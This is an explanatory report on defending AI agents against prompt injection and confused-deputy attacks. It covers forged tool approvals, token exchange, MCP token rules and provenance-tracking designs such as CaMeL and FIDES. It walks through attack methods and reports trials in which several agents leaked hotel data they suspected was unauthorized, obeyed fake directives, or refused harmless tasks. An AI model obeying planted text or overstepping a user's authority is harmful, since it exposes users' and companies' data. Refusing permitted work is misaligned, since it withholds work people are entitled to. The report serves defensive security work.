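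An attacker can also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that wear people down with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also describes OpenAI's Operator agent, which asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some tasks.

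The evidence favours asking users for approval only rarely, and showing them the exact recipient and values when the software does ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests people pay attention to a question that seems worth their time. A company could use code to allow or block routine calls and reserve human approval for large payments or irreversible deletions.

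### Forged calls and gaps in coverage

Human approval protects a tool only if the software ties the approval to the call that the person saw. Google's Agent Development Kit let developers mark a tool as needing confirmation, but it didn't compare the confirmation with the original tool and arguments. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an attacker who could alter the session's history could therefore forge an approval and run an unauthorized tool.

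The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of the company Stealth, presented this flaw in August 2026 along with related ones in Amazon's and Vercel's software. All three companies' runtimes accepted data that looked like an authorized call without confirming where it came from. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a logged-in user could submit a ready-made tool call, and the agent loop built into Amazon's AgentCore would run it without involving the model. In Vercel's software, malicious code inside an agent's sandbox could pass for an approved helper program and use tools outside the sandbox.

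Vercel's fix requires a one-time authorization that matches the tool name and input of a call the model actually made, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*. Amazon fixed AgentCore but left a similar shortcut in its Strands framework. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* tells developers to build an agent's message history from their own application, never from input a caller can influence.

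These flaws weaken the case for refusal more than the case for a gate. A model can't refuse a call it never sees, but a gate directly in front of the tool would still have checked the forged call's values and denied a payout to an unlisted account. The gate fails if it accepts a call because a person has supposedly approved it, or if the call reaches the tool by another route. Amazon's gateway, for example, checks only the traffic that passes through it. Code in an interpreter with its own execution role can contact Amazon's storage service directly, so the operator also has to limit the interpreter's network access and the role's permissions.

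A gate can also miss one of a call's arguments. In July 2026 Amazon repaired a web-request tool in Strands that attached a login credential only when the destination was on an approved list. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) explains that the model could also choose an intermediary server for the request. Planted text could make it choose the attacker's server, which would receive the credential even though the destination was approved. ScopeGate's published procedure has the same gap, because its second stage checks only the arguments that the policy restricts. An operator can close the gap by denying any call with an argument that the policy doesn't mention, or by removing that argument from the tool so the model can't set it.

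## The case for giving the agent only the caller's authority

One defence is for the agent to reach each service with the permissions of the user who made the request, instead of running under one powerful login that works for everybody's records. This arrangement is called *on-behalf-of access*. Users can't gain extra access through the agent because it has no more authority than they do.

An agent with only the user's authority can never reach something that the user can't, so no target can satisfy both halves of Siu and colleagues' test. When the employee asks for everyone's salary, the human resources database rejects the query because it arrives with the employee's own permissions.

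Giving the agent only the caller's authority also saves a company from keeping the same access rules in two places. A gate in front of the tools needs its own record of who may see what, and that record can go out of date. A service that already controls access by user can apply those rules to the agent's requests, even if a tool's author forgot to check the user. The medical assistant that Quarkslab tested would have protected patient 2's history if the records database had received John Doe's login instead of the application's.

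### How token exchange works

The agent needs a way to prove which user it is acting for. When a user signs in, the company's *identity provider* (the service that handles its logins) issues a login token. The token is a signed statement of who the user is, which application the token is for and when it expires. A service that trusts the identity provider can verify the signature and detect whether an attacker has changed the name on the token.

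Because the token is for one application, other services should reject it. *Token exchange*, an OAuth standard also known as RFC 8693, lets software trade it for a token that another service accepts. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, guidance from August 2026, gives an example in which the Sales and Finance departments share an agent. The agent looks up customers in Salesforce, a service for managing customer records:

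1. A Sales employee signs in, and the identity provider issues a token that includes the employee's department.
2. The chat application sends the employee's question and token to AgentCore, which verifies the signature, expiry date, issuer and department before it runs any of the agent's code.
3. AgentCore gives the agent a second token that ties this agent to this employee. It works only with AgentCore's own services.
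4. When the agent needs Salesforce, it presents the second token to AgentCore's identity service. That service sends Salesforce the employee's identity, along with a secret that proves the request comes from the company. The agent never sees the secret.
5. Salesforce finds the employee's account and returns a token for it.
6. The agent queries Salesforce with this token, and Salesforce applies the employee's usual permissions.

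If an attacker plants text instructing the agent to collect Finance's invoices, Salesforce still returns only what the Sales employee is allowed to see. The agent can't request a token for somebody in Finance either, because the token from step 3 identifies the employee who signed in.

The guidance recommends this approach over two older ones. In one, the agent signs in with a service account, which gives it broad access, so it has to filter the results itself. In the other, the agent asks the user to approve each service in a browser, which gives it the right permissions but only works if the user is present.

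For DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, the agent presents the user's token to AWS and receives temporary credentials labelled with the user's department, which last 15 minutes in the example. AWS copies the label from the signed token, so the model's output can't change it. A permission rule limits the credentials to that department's rows. The agent's execution role can't read the table, so an attacker who stole the role's credentials from the metadata service, as Zenity's researchers did, would still need a user's signed token to read any customer records.

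Document search is a weak spot in the same example because AWS's permission system can't inspect the search filter. The agent's code has to add the user's department to each search. The execution role therefore needs access to every department's documents, and anyone with the role's credentials could search without the filter. AWS acknowledges that only the application enforces this control, and suggests separate document stores for companies that need stricter isolation.

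On-behalf-of access doesn't protect an admin panel that accepts requests from any machine on the company network. The panel doesn't check the user's identity, so the agent never needs to present the user's token. The panel's owner would first have to add a login for on-behalf-of access to work.

### MCP's rules on tokens

An MCP server often sits between an agent and another company's service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the standard's July revision, forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the agent, even though that would be the simplest way to act for the user. The server has to reject any token that wasn't issued specifically for it. To call another service, it has to use a separate token from that service's authorization server.

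Suppose Alice's agent uses one MCP server for her calendar and another for her invoices, and both accept any valid token with her name on it. Whoever runs the calendar server could take the token her agent sends there and use it to read her invoices. If each token names a single recipient (its *audience*) and the invoice server checks the audience, it will reject the calendar server's token.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives further reasons. A service that receives a forwarded token may log the request under the wrong identity, which makes an incident harder to investigate. A client that holds a token for the final service can also call that service directly and bypass any usage limits the MCP server imposes.

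But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization itself optional, so a server can comply with the standard without checking any tokens. Developers have also complained that the ban on forwarding tokens left them without an obvious alternative. *MCP's identity crisis* (2025), a blog post about an earlier revision, pointed out that the protocol provided no standard way for a server to sign in to the service behind it. Token exchange is one solution if that service supports it.

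The rules also don't control what an agent does with a valid token, so a prompt-injected agent can present one to the correct server and make a request it shouldn't. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) credits the July revision with stopping a token for one server from working at another, but still rates MCP as vulnerable to confused deputies by default.

#### The standard's own "confused deputy"

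MCP's documents use the term "confused deputy" for a narrower flaw in the login process, one that can occur without a model or any planted text. The deputy is an MCP server that connects many client programs to an outside service. The server has one fixed ID with that service, whichever client is using it. When a user first approves the connection, the outside service sets a cookie in the user's browser so that the user won't have to approve it again.

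An attacker registers a client with the MCP server and sends the user a link. If the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie from the user's earlier approval and skips the approval screen. The MCP server then sends a login code to the attacker's client, and the attacker exchanges the code for access to the user's account. This fits the definition of a confused deputy because the user's earlier approval gave the server access that the attacker lacked.

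The attack depends on the fixed ID, the cookie, open registration of clients, and a server that doesn't ask the user about each new client. To address the last of these, the Model Context Protocol requires the server to show its own approval page before it contacts the outside service. The page must name the client, list the access it wants and give the address that will receive the code. According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, the July revision also deprecated the open registration method, although deprecated features can stay in use for a long time.

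Following the advice on confused deputies in MCP's documentation fixes the login process, but the agent can still obey instructions in text it reads, such as a hotel review.

### Credential brokers and agent identities

A company whose agent uses ten outside services may have to write ten versions of the token exchange. On 29 November 2026 Amazon announced a public preview of a *credential broker*, which obtains and stores credentials for other software. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に* reports that the broker supports Salesforce, Snowflake, Databricks, and the Microsoft and Google clouds. The agent's code receives only short-lived OAuth tokens, and when the agent acts for a user, it has only that user's permissions.

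Amazon has also previewed identities for individual agents. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* explains that these identities use evidence from the service running each agent to distinguish agents that share an execution role. Companies can refer to the identities in access rules and see them in logs. For example, a rule could let only the payroll agent open its memory, even if a support agent has the same role.

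The two products reflect different ideas about whose permissions an agent should have. The Swiss outlet Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* describes the new identities as an alternative to giving agents an employee's permissions, which is what the broker does. A company can combine the two by requiring that both the user and the agent have permission. For example, a finance director may be allowed to read the payroll, but the director's travel-booking agent has no reason to. Both products are still previews, so there is no public evidence yet of how well companies use them.

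In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman proposes a stricter broker as a draft internet standard. One component decides whether to grant each request but holds no credentials. Another holds the credentials and issues them only after the first has signed an approval. In Hartman's example, an agent that monitors a company's servers receives a token that can only read performance data and expires after 60 seconds, instead of keeping permanent credentials for four services.

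Hartman argues that an attacker who hijacks this agent can't move on to the database, because the database credential doesn't exist yet. That is true if the attacker only steals the token. But an injected agent can ask the broker for database access, which it is allowed to have, and the broker will grant it if the request looks routine. Hartman would require human approval for riskier requests and plant fake credentials to expose intruders. These measures help, but the broker still protects better against token theft than against an injected agent that can keep making requests.

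### A deputy that can't be trusted to choose

Token exchange would tell the hotel database that a request comes from the regional manager. But the manager may see 40 hotels, and the model still supplies the hotel number. Baig and colleagues designed their system around this problem. They call a deputy *stochastic* when it meets three conditions:

1. It has authority over more than the current request needs, and it selects what to use.
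2. Nothing guarantees that its selection is correct, and the same input can lead to different selections.
3. Instructions and data reach it through the same channel, so anybody who can put text where it reads can compete with the user's instructions.

Hardy's compiler met only the first condition. It always wrote to the same file when given the same command, and it never treated the source code it was compiling as instructions about where to write.

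Baig and colleagues conclude that no security argument should depend on the deputy choosing correctly, so they take the choice of hotel away from the model. This involves changes in three places.

A conventional tool for reading reservations takes a hotel number and a row limit. Theirs takes a row limit and filters such as dates, but no hotel number. A model that has read the supplier's email may try to look up hotel 12, but the tool call has no field for the number.

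The server still needs a list of hotels to search, called the *scope*. It gets this list from the user's login token, where the identity provider records the user's hotels as group memberships and signs the token. The server verifies the signature and ignores any other statement of identity in the request. The researchers sent their live server seven kinds of request with a missing, expired or altered token, and it rejected them all. They didn't test whether it accepted a valid token.

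In the stronger of two versions, the tool server can't open the database's tables, only *views* of them, which return just the rows for the hotels in scope. If a developer writes a query that names a table directly, the database returns an error. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have a built-in feature for this, called row-level security. MySQL, which the hotel company uses, doesn't, so the researchers had to build the views themselves.

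The weaker version leaves the database unchanged and sends every query through one module of the application, which adds the hotel filter. The module refuses queries that developers write by hand, so forgetting the filter causes a crash instead of a leak. But the application's database login can still read every hotel's data, so code that bypasses the module can too. The live system runs this version. The researchers tested the views only on a local copy, because changing the live database required approval they didn't have.

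### The 373 trials

To test the change to the tool, Baig and colleagues gave agents a hotel task on behalf of a user who was entitled to three hotels but was working in one. They compared three designs:

- **Checked argument:** the model supplies a hotel number, and the server confirms that the user is entitled to that hotel.
- **No argument:** the server takes the hotel from the session.
- **Checked argument with a rule:** the model also has an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data, whoever asks.

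The agents received four kinds of request: the ordinary task, a user asking for a second hotel's figures as a comparison, an injection written to look like an official system directive, and an injection hidden in a guest's note that the tool returned. The researchers looked for leaks in the server's log and disregarded the agents' accounts of their actions.

With the checked argument, agents given the comparison request asked for the second hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it every time. Without the argument, no tool call could name another hotel, but 12 of 56 trials still leaked data because the test stored the session's scope where agents could alter it. A signed credential should close that gap.

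With the written rule, there were also no leaks in 33 comparison trials. Claude Opus 5 fetched the second hotel in all 18 trials without the rule and in none of the 18 with it. But no leaks in 33 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and the researchers tried the rule only on Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. Removing the argument has the advantage that neither a later model nor a better-worded attack can put it back.

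How often the agents tried depended heavily on the model. These are the leaks with the checked argument and no rule:

| Model | Comparison request | Fake directive | Planted guest note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, combined | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
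| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, combined | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Claude recognized both injections but always answered the comparison request, which contained little to raise suspicion. Several agents noted that the user might not be authorized and then included the figures anyway. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed every fake directive and ignored every planted note, so a company that had tested only the notes would have thought it safe. The GPT-5.6 models refused everything, so switching to one of them from GPT-5.4 mini would have changed the agent's behavior without any change to the company's own code.

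Most cells have too few trials to estimate a rate for any one model. Three leaks in three trials are consistent with a true rate as low as 37%, and the two small open models each had one trial per cell. The GPT-5.6 models are three tiers of one generation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models from three companies would be. The overall rate of 26 in 41 isn't typical of any model, since five of the eight complied every time and three never did.

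These caveats don't apply to the server's behaviour. Its code approves any hotel on the user's list, so it would have approved the twenty-seventh request too. The trials mainly measure how often a model makes such a request. They give almost no evidence of whether agents work as well without the argument, because the ordinary task ran only three times, always with Claude.

Three of the four researchers work for the company that operates the hotel system, so they have an interest in the design. But they report a good deal against it, including leaks, slow queries and their earlier claims that they had to withdraw.

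### Does Hardy's remedy still work?

Baig and colleagues argue that the classical remedies assume the deputy can tell instructions from data, and that a language model can't. They apply this objection both to passing the deputy a capability (Hardy's unforgeable reference) and to teaching it to check permissions. A model given capabilities for hotels 7 and 12 might use the one for hotel 12 because of an instruction in an email.

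A defender of capabilities can reply that the model shouldn't have had the capability for hotel 12. If the task concerns hotel 7, the runtime should hold only the capability for hotel 7. The supplier's email can still name hotel 12, and the model may be completely confused about whose instructions it is following, but naming the hotel doesn't give the model access to it.

The reply is largely right. The first condition in the definition of a stochastic deputy is that it has more authority than the request needs, and an agent with a single capability for hotel 7 doesn't meet that condition, however unreliable its model is. Baig and colleagues concede much of this when they say that removing the hotel argument corresponds precisely to the classical capability response. They disagree with one version of Hardy's remedy, in which the deputy holds several capabilities and must use the right one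 each time. Miller and colleagues had already warned that a program can misuse capabilities in that situation.

Dantuluri and Sundi tried to measure how much narrower permissions help when one agent passes part of a job to another. Their software issues a new token at each handover, and the new token can't include any permission the old one lacked. They simulated 2,000 jobs in a system with 8,100 possible actions. When the agents shared one broad credential, a hijacked helper could take all 8,100 actions. With the narrowing tokens, it could take 1.5 on average.

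The drop was so large partly because the shared credential permitted everything and the helpers' tasks were tiny. Dantuluri and Sundi also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The useful finding is that the helper's access depended on its task and wouldn't grow if the company added more systems. Checking each call took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so the delay is negligible.

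The capability view doesn't specify who decides which permissions a task needs. Tokens whose permissions can only be narrowed don't help if the agent handing over the work has been injected, since it can pass on any permission it holds. A person or program that hasn't read the supplier's email therefore has to choose hotel 7. In a program like Hardy's compiler, the user made that choice by supplying the file. A user who types "check tomorrow's arrivals" into a chat window hasn't named a hotel, so software has to work out which one they mean.

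### Systems with one shared account

Many older systems can't accept a user's identity from an agent, because they have a single login for the whole application. Salesforce can, but according to AWS's guidance, an administrator first has to register the company's identity provider with Salesforce, install code that handles the exchange, match each employee to a Salesforce account and write the sharing rules. If those rules give an employee too much access, the agent will have the same access when it acts for that employee.

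A company can put a small service in front of a system with a shared login to verify the user's token and add the filter, roughly as in the weaker version of the hotel design. This moves the check out of the model's control, but the shared login still gives access to everything, so the company has to make sure the agent can't reach the system except through the service.

### Slower queries

Filtering by user can also slow a database. An index on the hotel number lets the database go straight to hotel 7's rows. If the query instead passes each row's hotel number to a function that searches the user's list of hotels, the database has to read the whole index. In Baig and colleagues' tests with a list of three hotels, a query of this kind took 5.8 seconds. When they turned the list into a small table and matched hotel numbers against it, the query took 0.1 seconds. The improvement depended on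 an index on the hotel number, which about a fifth of the tables they examined lacked.

The live system, which uses the weaker version, builds its queries differently and took 0.45 seconds for three hotels. Between 10 and 15 hotels, the database switched to a slower method and query time rose from about one second to ten. A manager with 40 hotels would probably wait more than ten seconds for each such query. The views handled 20 hotels in 1.5 seconds, so in this system the safer version was also faster for users with the most access.

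The researchers trace most of the delay to a missing index, which an administrator could add, though they had no chance to test that. The security design also adds delay because the system opens a new database connection for every request, so that one user's scope can't carry over to the next. This took about 0.6 seconds over the researchers' remote connection and would take less on a local network.

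### Agents that run with no user present

An agent that compiles a report at three in the morning has no signed-in user to act for, and nobody is there to approve access in a browser. ITmedia reports that Amazon's credential broker handles this by having the user approve access once, then renewing the tokens in the background until the agent finishes its task.

The agent stays within that user's permissions, but the approval has become a standing one, so the agent can use it to follow instructions in an email that arrives while the user is asleep.

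Some jobs, such as a nightly comparison of all the company's hotel accounts, don't belong to any particular user. Running that comparison as the employee who set it up would give it access to everything that person can see, and it might stop working when they leave. Such a job needs its own identity with narrow permissions. But the agent then has authority that the people who write to it lack, which is the situation that on-behalf-of access was supposed to end.

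### Users who are entitled to a lot

An agent with only the manager's permissions can still be a confused deputy for a supplier who plants instructions in an email, because the supplier has no rights in the hotel system. According to AWS's guidance, prompt manipulation cannot get past the limits of the user's permissions. That is correct where the receiving service enforces those limits, but everything within them stays exposed. In Amazon's example, planted text could still make the agent collect every contract the Sales employee can open.

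An agent also combines permissions that used to be separate in practice. Hartman points out that one agent may have access to a person's email, source code, support tickets and cloud account. Each permission may be reasonable by itself, but together they can let a message in the inbox set off a search of the source code.

The design by Baig and colleagues doesn't fully solve this either. Its formal goal is that no series of tool calls ever returns a row the user isn't entitled to see. A conventional check on a hotel number achieves the same goal if every tool applies it correctly, but the design also makes it hard for a developer to forget the check or leave a second table unfiltered.

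The protection in the trials came from further limiting the session to one of the user's three hotels. The live system takes its scope from the login token, which for the regional manager lists all 40 hotels. A reservations tool with no hotel argument would search all of them. Where a tool has to work on a single hotel, the design again lets the model choose one from the manager's list, and the server confirms only that the hotel is on the list.

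An application could do better by having the manager select a hotel from a menu before the chat begins. Ordinary code would then limit the session to that hotel. In the earlier example, the agent could reach only 5,000 reservations instead of 200,000, and the supplier's email could not change that limit.

But a regional manager's job is largely to compare hotels, and people use agents partly to avoid clicking through 40 menus. To answer "Which of my hotels has the most empty rooms this weekend?", the agent needs the manager's full authority over all 40. An instruction in the supplier's email to fetch those hotels' bookings would require the same permissions, so the software would have to track which text each request came from to tell them apart.

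## The case for tracking where each argument came from

Since the regional manager is allowed to see hotel 12, software can tell a wanted lookup from an unwanted one only by where the number 12 came from. If the manager typed it, the call should run. If it came from the supplier's email, the software should block the call or ask the manager. Engineers who favour this defence design the runtime to record the origin of each value and to check that origin before each tool call.

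The best reason to track an argument's origin is that the runtime can record it as a fact, without having to judge intent. If the runtime fetched a piece of text from the manager's inbox, nothing written in the text can change where it came from.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

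1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program in restricted Python. It has seen no outside content.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables that the privileged model doesn't read.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a name in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
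4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and tracks which values went into which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose the manager asks for a summary of the supplier's email and a list of hotel 7's arrivals. The privileged model writes 7 into the program because the request contains that number. An instruction in the email to look up hotel 12 reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call the reservations tool. Separating the two models stops this attack without any policy.

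The labels matter when outside text legitimately supplies an argument. In one example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends him a message. An attacker who posts a false address in the channel can redirect the message without changing the plan, because the plan uses whatever address the quarantined model returns. A policy can deny the call because the address is labelled as coming from the channel.

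### FIDES: two labels on everything

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that puts two labels on each piece of data. The *integrity* label is either trusted or untrusted. The *confidentiality* label can be public or secret, or list the people allowed to read the data. A value derived from two others is untrusted if either of them is, and only people allowed to read both may read the result.

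Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, contains unreleased sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about sales. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex.

Costa and colleagues build their rules from two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data influenced neither the choice of tool nor its arguments. The second lets the agent send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

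The model in FIDES works one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance, and the runtime replaces untrusted results with variable names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, have a quarantined model process it, or open it. Opening it makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the policies then block consequential tools. The designers also propose restricting the quarantined model to yes-or-no answers, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker can still falsify the answer but controls only one bit, and a policy might allow that much influence.

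### A web address found in a review

In the hotel review example, the traveller asked only whether the hotel was quiet. A CaMeL plan for that question would fetch the hotel's page and have the quarantined model answer from the reviews. The plan contains no second fetch, so the instruction planted in the review to open an internal address has no effect.

Now suppose the traveller asks the assistant to open a noise survey that one reviewer links to. The plan has to fetch the page, extract the link, fetch whatever it leads to and summarise that. The attacker's review gives the metadata service's address as the link to the survey. The quarantined model returns this address, the interpreter labels it as coming from the reviews, and the plan passes it to the fetch tool.

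A strict policy for that tool accepts addresses only from the user or the operator. This blocks the attack, but it also blocks a link to a genuine survey in the reviews. A looser policy might accept addresses from untrusted text if the request contains no private data. It would let the metadata request through unless the tool also checked the destination.

The confidentiality label gives a second chance to stop the theft. If the runtime labels the credentials as readable only by the company, a policy will block sending them to the attacker's website. This works only if someone has written a rule that assigns that label. A tool that labels everything it fetches as a public web page would label the credentials public too.

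### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. AgentDojo plants injections in the data the agent reads. With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off and none with them on.

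CaMeL does as well on security. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded in an adapted run. Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed runs. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the user's task would never include, so planning before reading was generally enough to stop it.

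The drawback is that agents finish fewer tasks. The table shows the share of harmless tasks they completed. The CaMeL rows come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). Its experiments divided each job among several agents and set no policies, so these rows measure only how much planning before reading reduces completion.

| Defence and model | Tasks | Without the defence | With it |
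|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-4.1 | All four | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.5 | All four | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| CaMeL without policies, Claude Fable 5 | All four, excluding refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% |

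Stronger models lose much less, presumably because they are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. The Fable 5 row excludes 52 harmless tasks that the model refused, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

Policies further reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, and better models may not fix this. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. A different, cheaper model also scored 37.5% with them on, which suggests that the policies ruled out many of the tasks whichever model did the planning. *SecureClaw* reports a lower figure for CaMeL, 29 of 97 tasks, but it presents a rival design, and the comparison required changes to CaMeL's code. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, which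 is hard to reconcile with either result.

CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task.

The results showing zero successful attacks call for some caution, because AgentDojo's attacks are getting old. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of them with no defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one defence that works outside the model against attackers who adapt, but left CaMeL for future work. The better reason to trust these designs is their structure, because a planner that never reads the attacker's text can't follow instructions in it.

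### When the next step is in the untrusted text

Some requests can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list in an email, the email has to determine the actions. AgentDojo contains few such tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of its 97 tasks as needing the agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition and count about 20.

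Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the shopper to log in first. CaMeL and other designs that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. Real work probably falls between the two benchmarks, since Li and colleagues chose only tasks of this difficult kind.

The designers' main answer is *endorsement*, deliberately marking untrusted data as trusted. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, lets the planning model write endorsements into its program before the model sees any outside data. Randori also tests the program in a simulated environment, so it can correct mistakes without reading anything an attacker wrote. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies. Across three models, it resisted all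 but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

Both failures came from the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Because the user had told the agent to follow the file, knowing that the payment details came from the file couldn't distinguish the right payment from the wrong one. CaMeL's designers exclude this case from the attacks their system is meant to stop, and Garby and colleagues regard it as a limit of the whole approach. A company can still use other protections, such as a list of approved payees.

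### Asking the user to vouch for data

In Prudentia, a successor to FIDES, the user does the endorsing. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with ten tasks. An agent that opened the email without endorsement would need ten approvals, one for each action. Prudentia can ask the user once whether they trust the email, then carry out all ten tasks.

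Kolluri and colleagues also argue that comparisons like the table above are unfair to these defences, because real products make an undefended agent ask a person to approve each consequential step. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent could finish only 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without such an approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. This argument is strong where the alternative is constant prompting, but it doesn't apply to a public support assistant, which has no trusted employee to ask.

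People who approve too readily, as many did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, remain a problem. In their security results for Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would stop any harmful action, but they didn't test this with real users. Prudentia does ask for approval less often, and the policy engine decides when to ask, so planted text can't suppress the question. But endorsement also makes each answer matter more, because a user who vouches for an email containing a hidden instruction has approved every action that follows from it.

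### Labels and policies in real software

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES, which takes this approach, was available as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Its example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger's report contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The model may open the file, but the runtime labels the contents private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person.

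Microsoft and GitHub have also added labels to GitHub's MCP server, and experimental support for them to Copilot CLI, a programming agent. The server labels material from public repositories untrusted and material from private ones trusted. This is a workable approximation, but if an employee pastes a customer's email into a private repository, any attacker's text in it will be labeled trusted.

To connect another MCP server through Microsoft's open-source gateway, a developer has to describe the output of each tool, write a function that works out its labels, and write or choose a policy. A company with dozens of tools has to do as much work as it would for per-call rules, plus the labelling. In the Agent Framework, a tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, which removes the protection without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse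 this default.

The labels also spread. Once the model has read one untrusted bug report, everything later in the run is labeled untrusted unless the developer removes the report from the context. Hiding the report in a variable avoids this, but it requires a second model call, and the main model has to work from summaries.

Policy mistakes can do harm if they are discovered late. CaMeLoT checks every path through a CaMeL plan's program before any tool runs. If a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeLoT can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and send the planner a description of what to fix. It may also reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

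### Content that misleads without giving orders

An attacker can do harm without adding a step to the plan. Costa and colleagues point out that a malicious email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent would send to the right person with the right tool. A policy that requires trusted message text would prevent this, but it would also prevent the agent from ever sending a summary of outside email.

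Agents that operate websites are more exposed, because their plans need branches for whatever the screen might show. An attacker can choose the branch by changing what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this *branch steering*. In its example, an advertisement is disguised as a cookie notice, and the agent clicks it because its plan includes dismissing such notices.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks worked 89.5% of the time against an agent with separate planning and reading models. Before the agent sees any page, the paper's own system, COBRA, sets limits on the sites each branch may contact and, where a description of the site is available, the operations and values it may use. Proxies then check the requests that the agent's clicks produce. No attack succeeded against COBRA,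 and it kept 97% of the other agent's performance on harmless tasks.

The 0% attack success rate is encouraging, but the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the action broke the limits in force at that moment. The result therefore shows that the proxies enforced the limits. It is weaker evidence that the limits were tight enough, since a harmful action within them would not have counted.

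### Gaps in the tracking

Tracking where data came from is reliable only if the software does it correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string. They also found that a program could reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. If code changes a public variable only when a bank balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, yet CaMeL still labels the variable public. Randori runs on an interpreter whose label tracking they proved sound by computer, which rules out this class of error in that interpreter.

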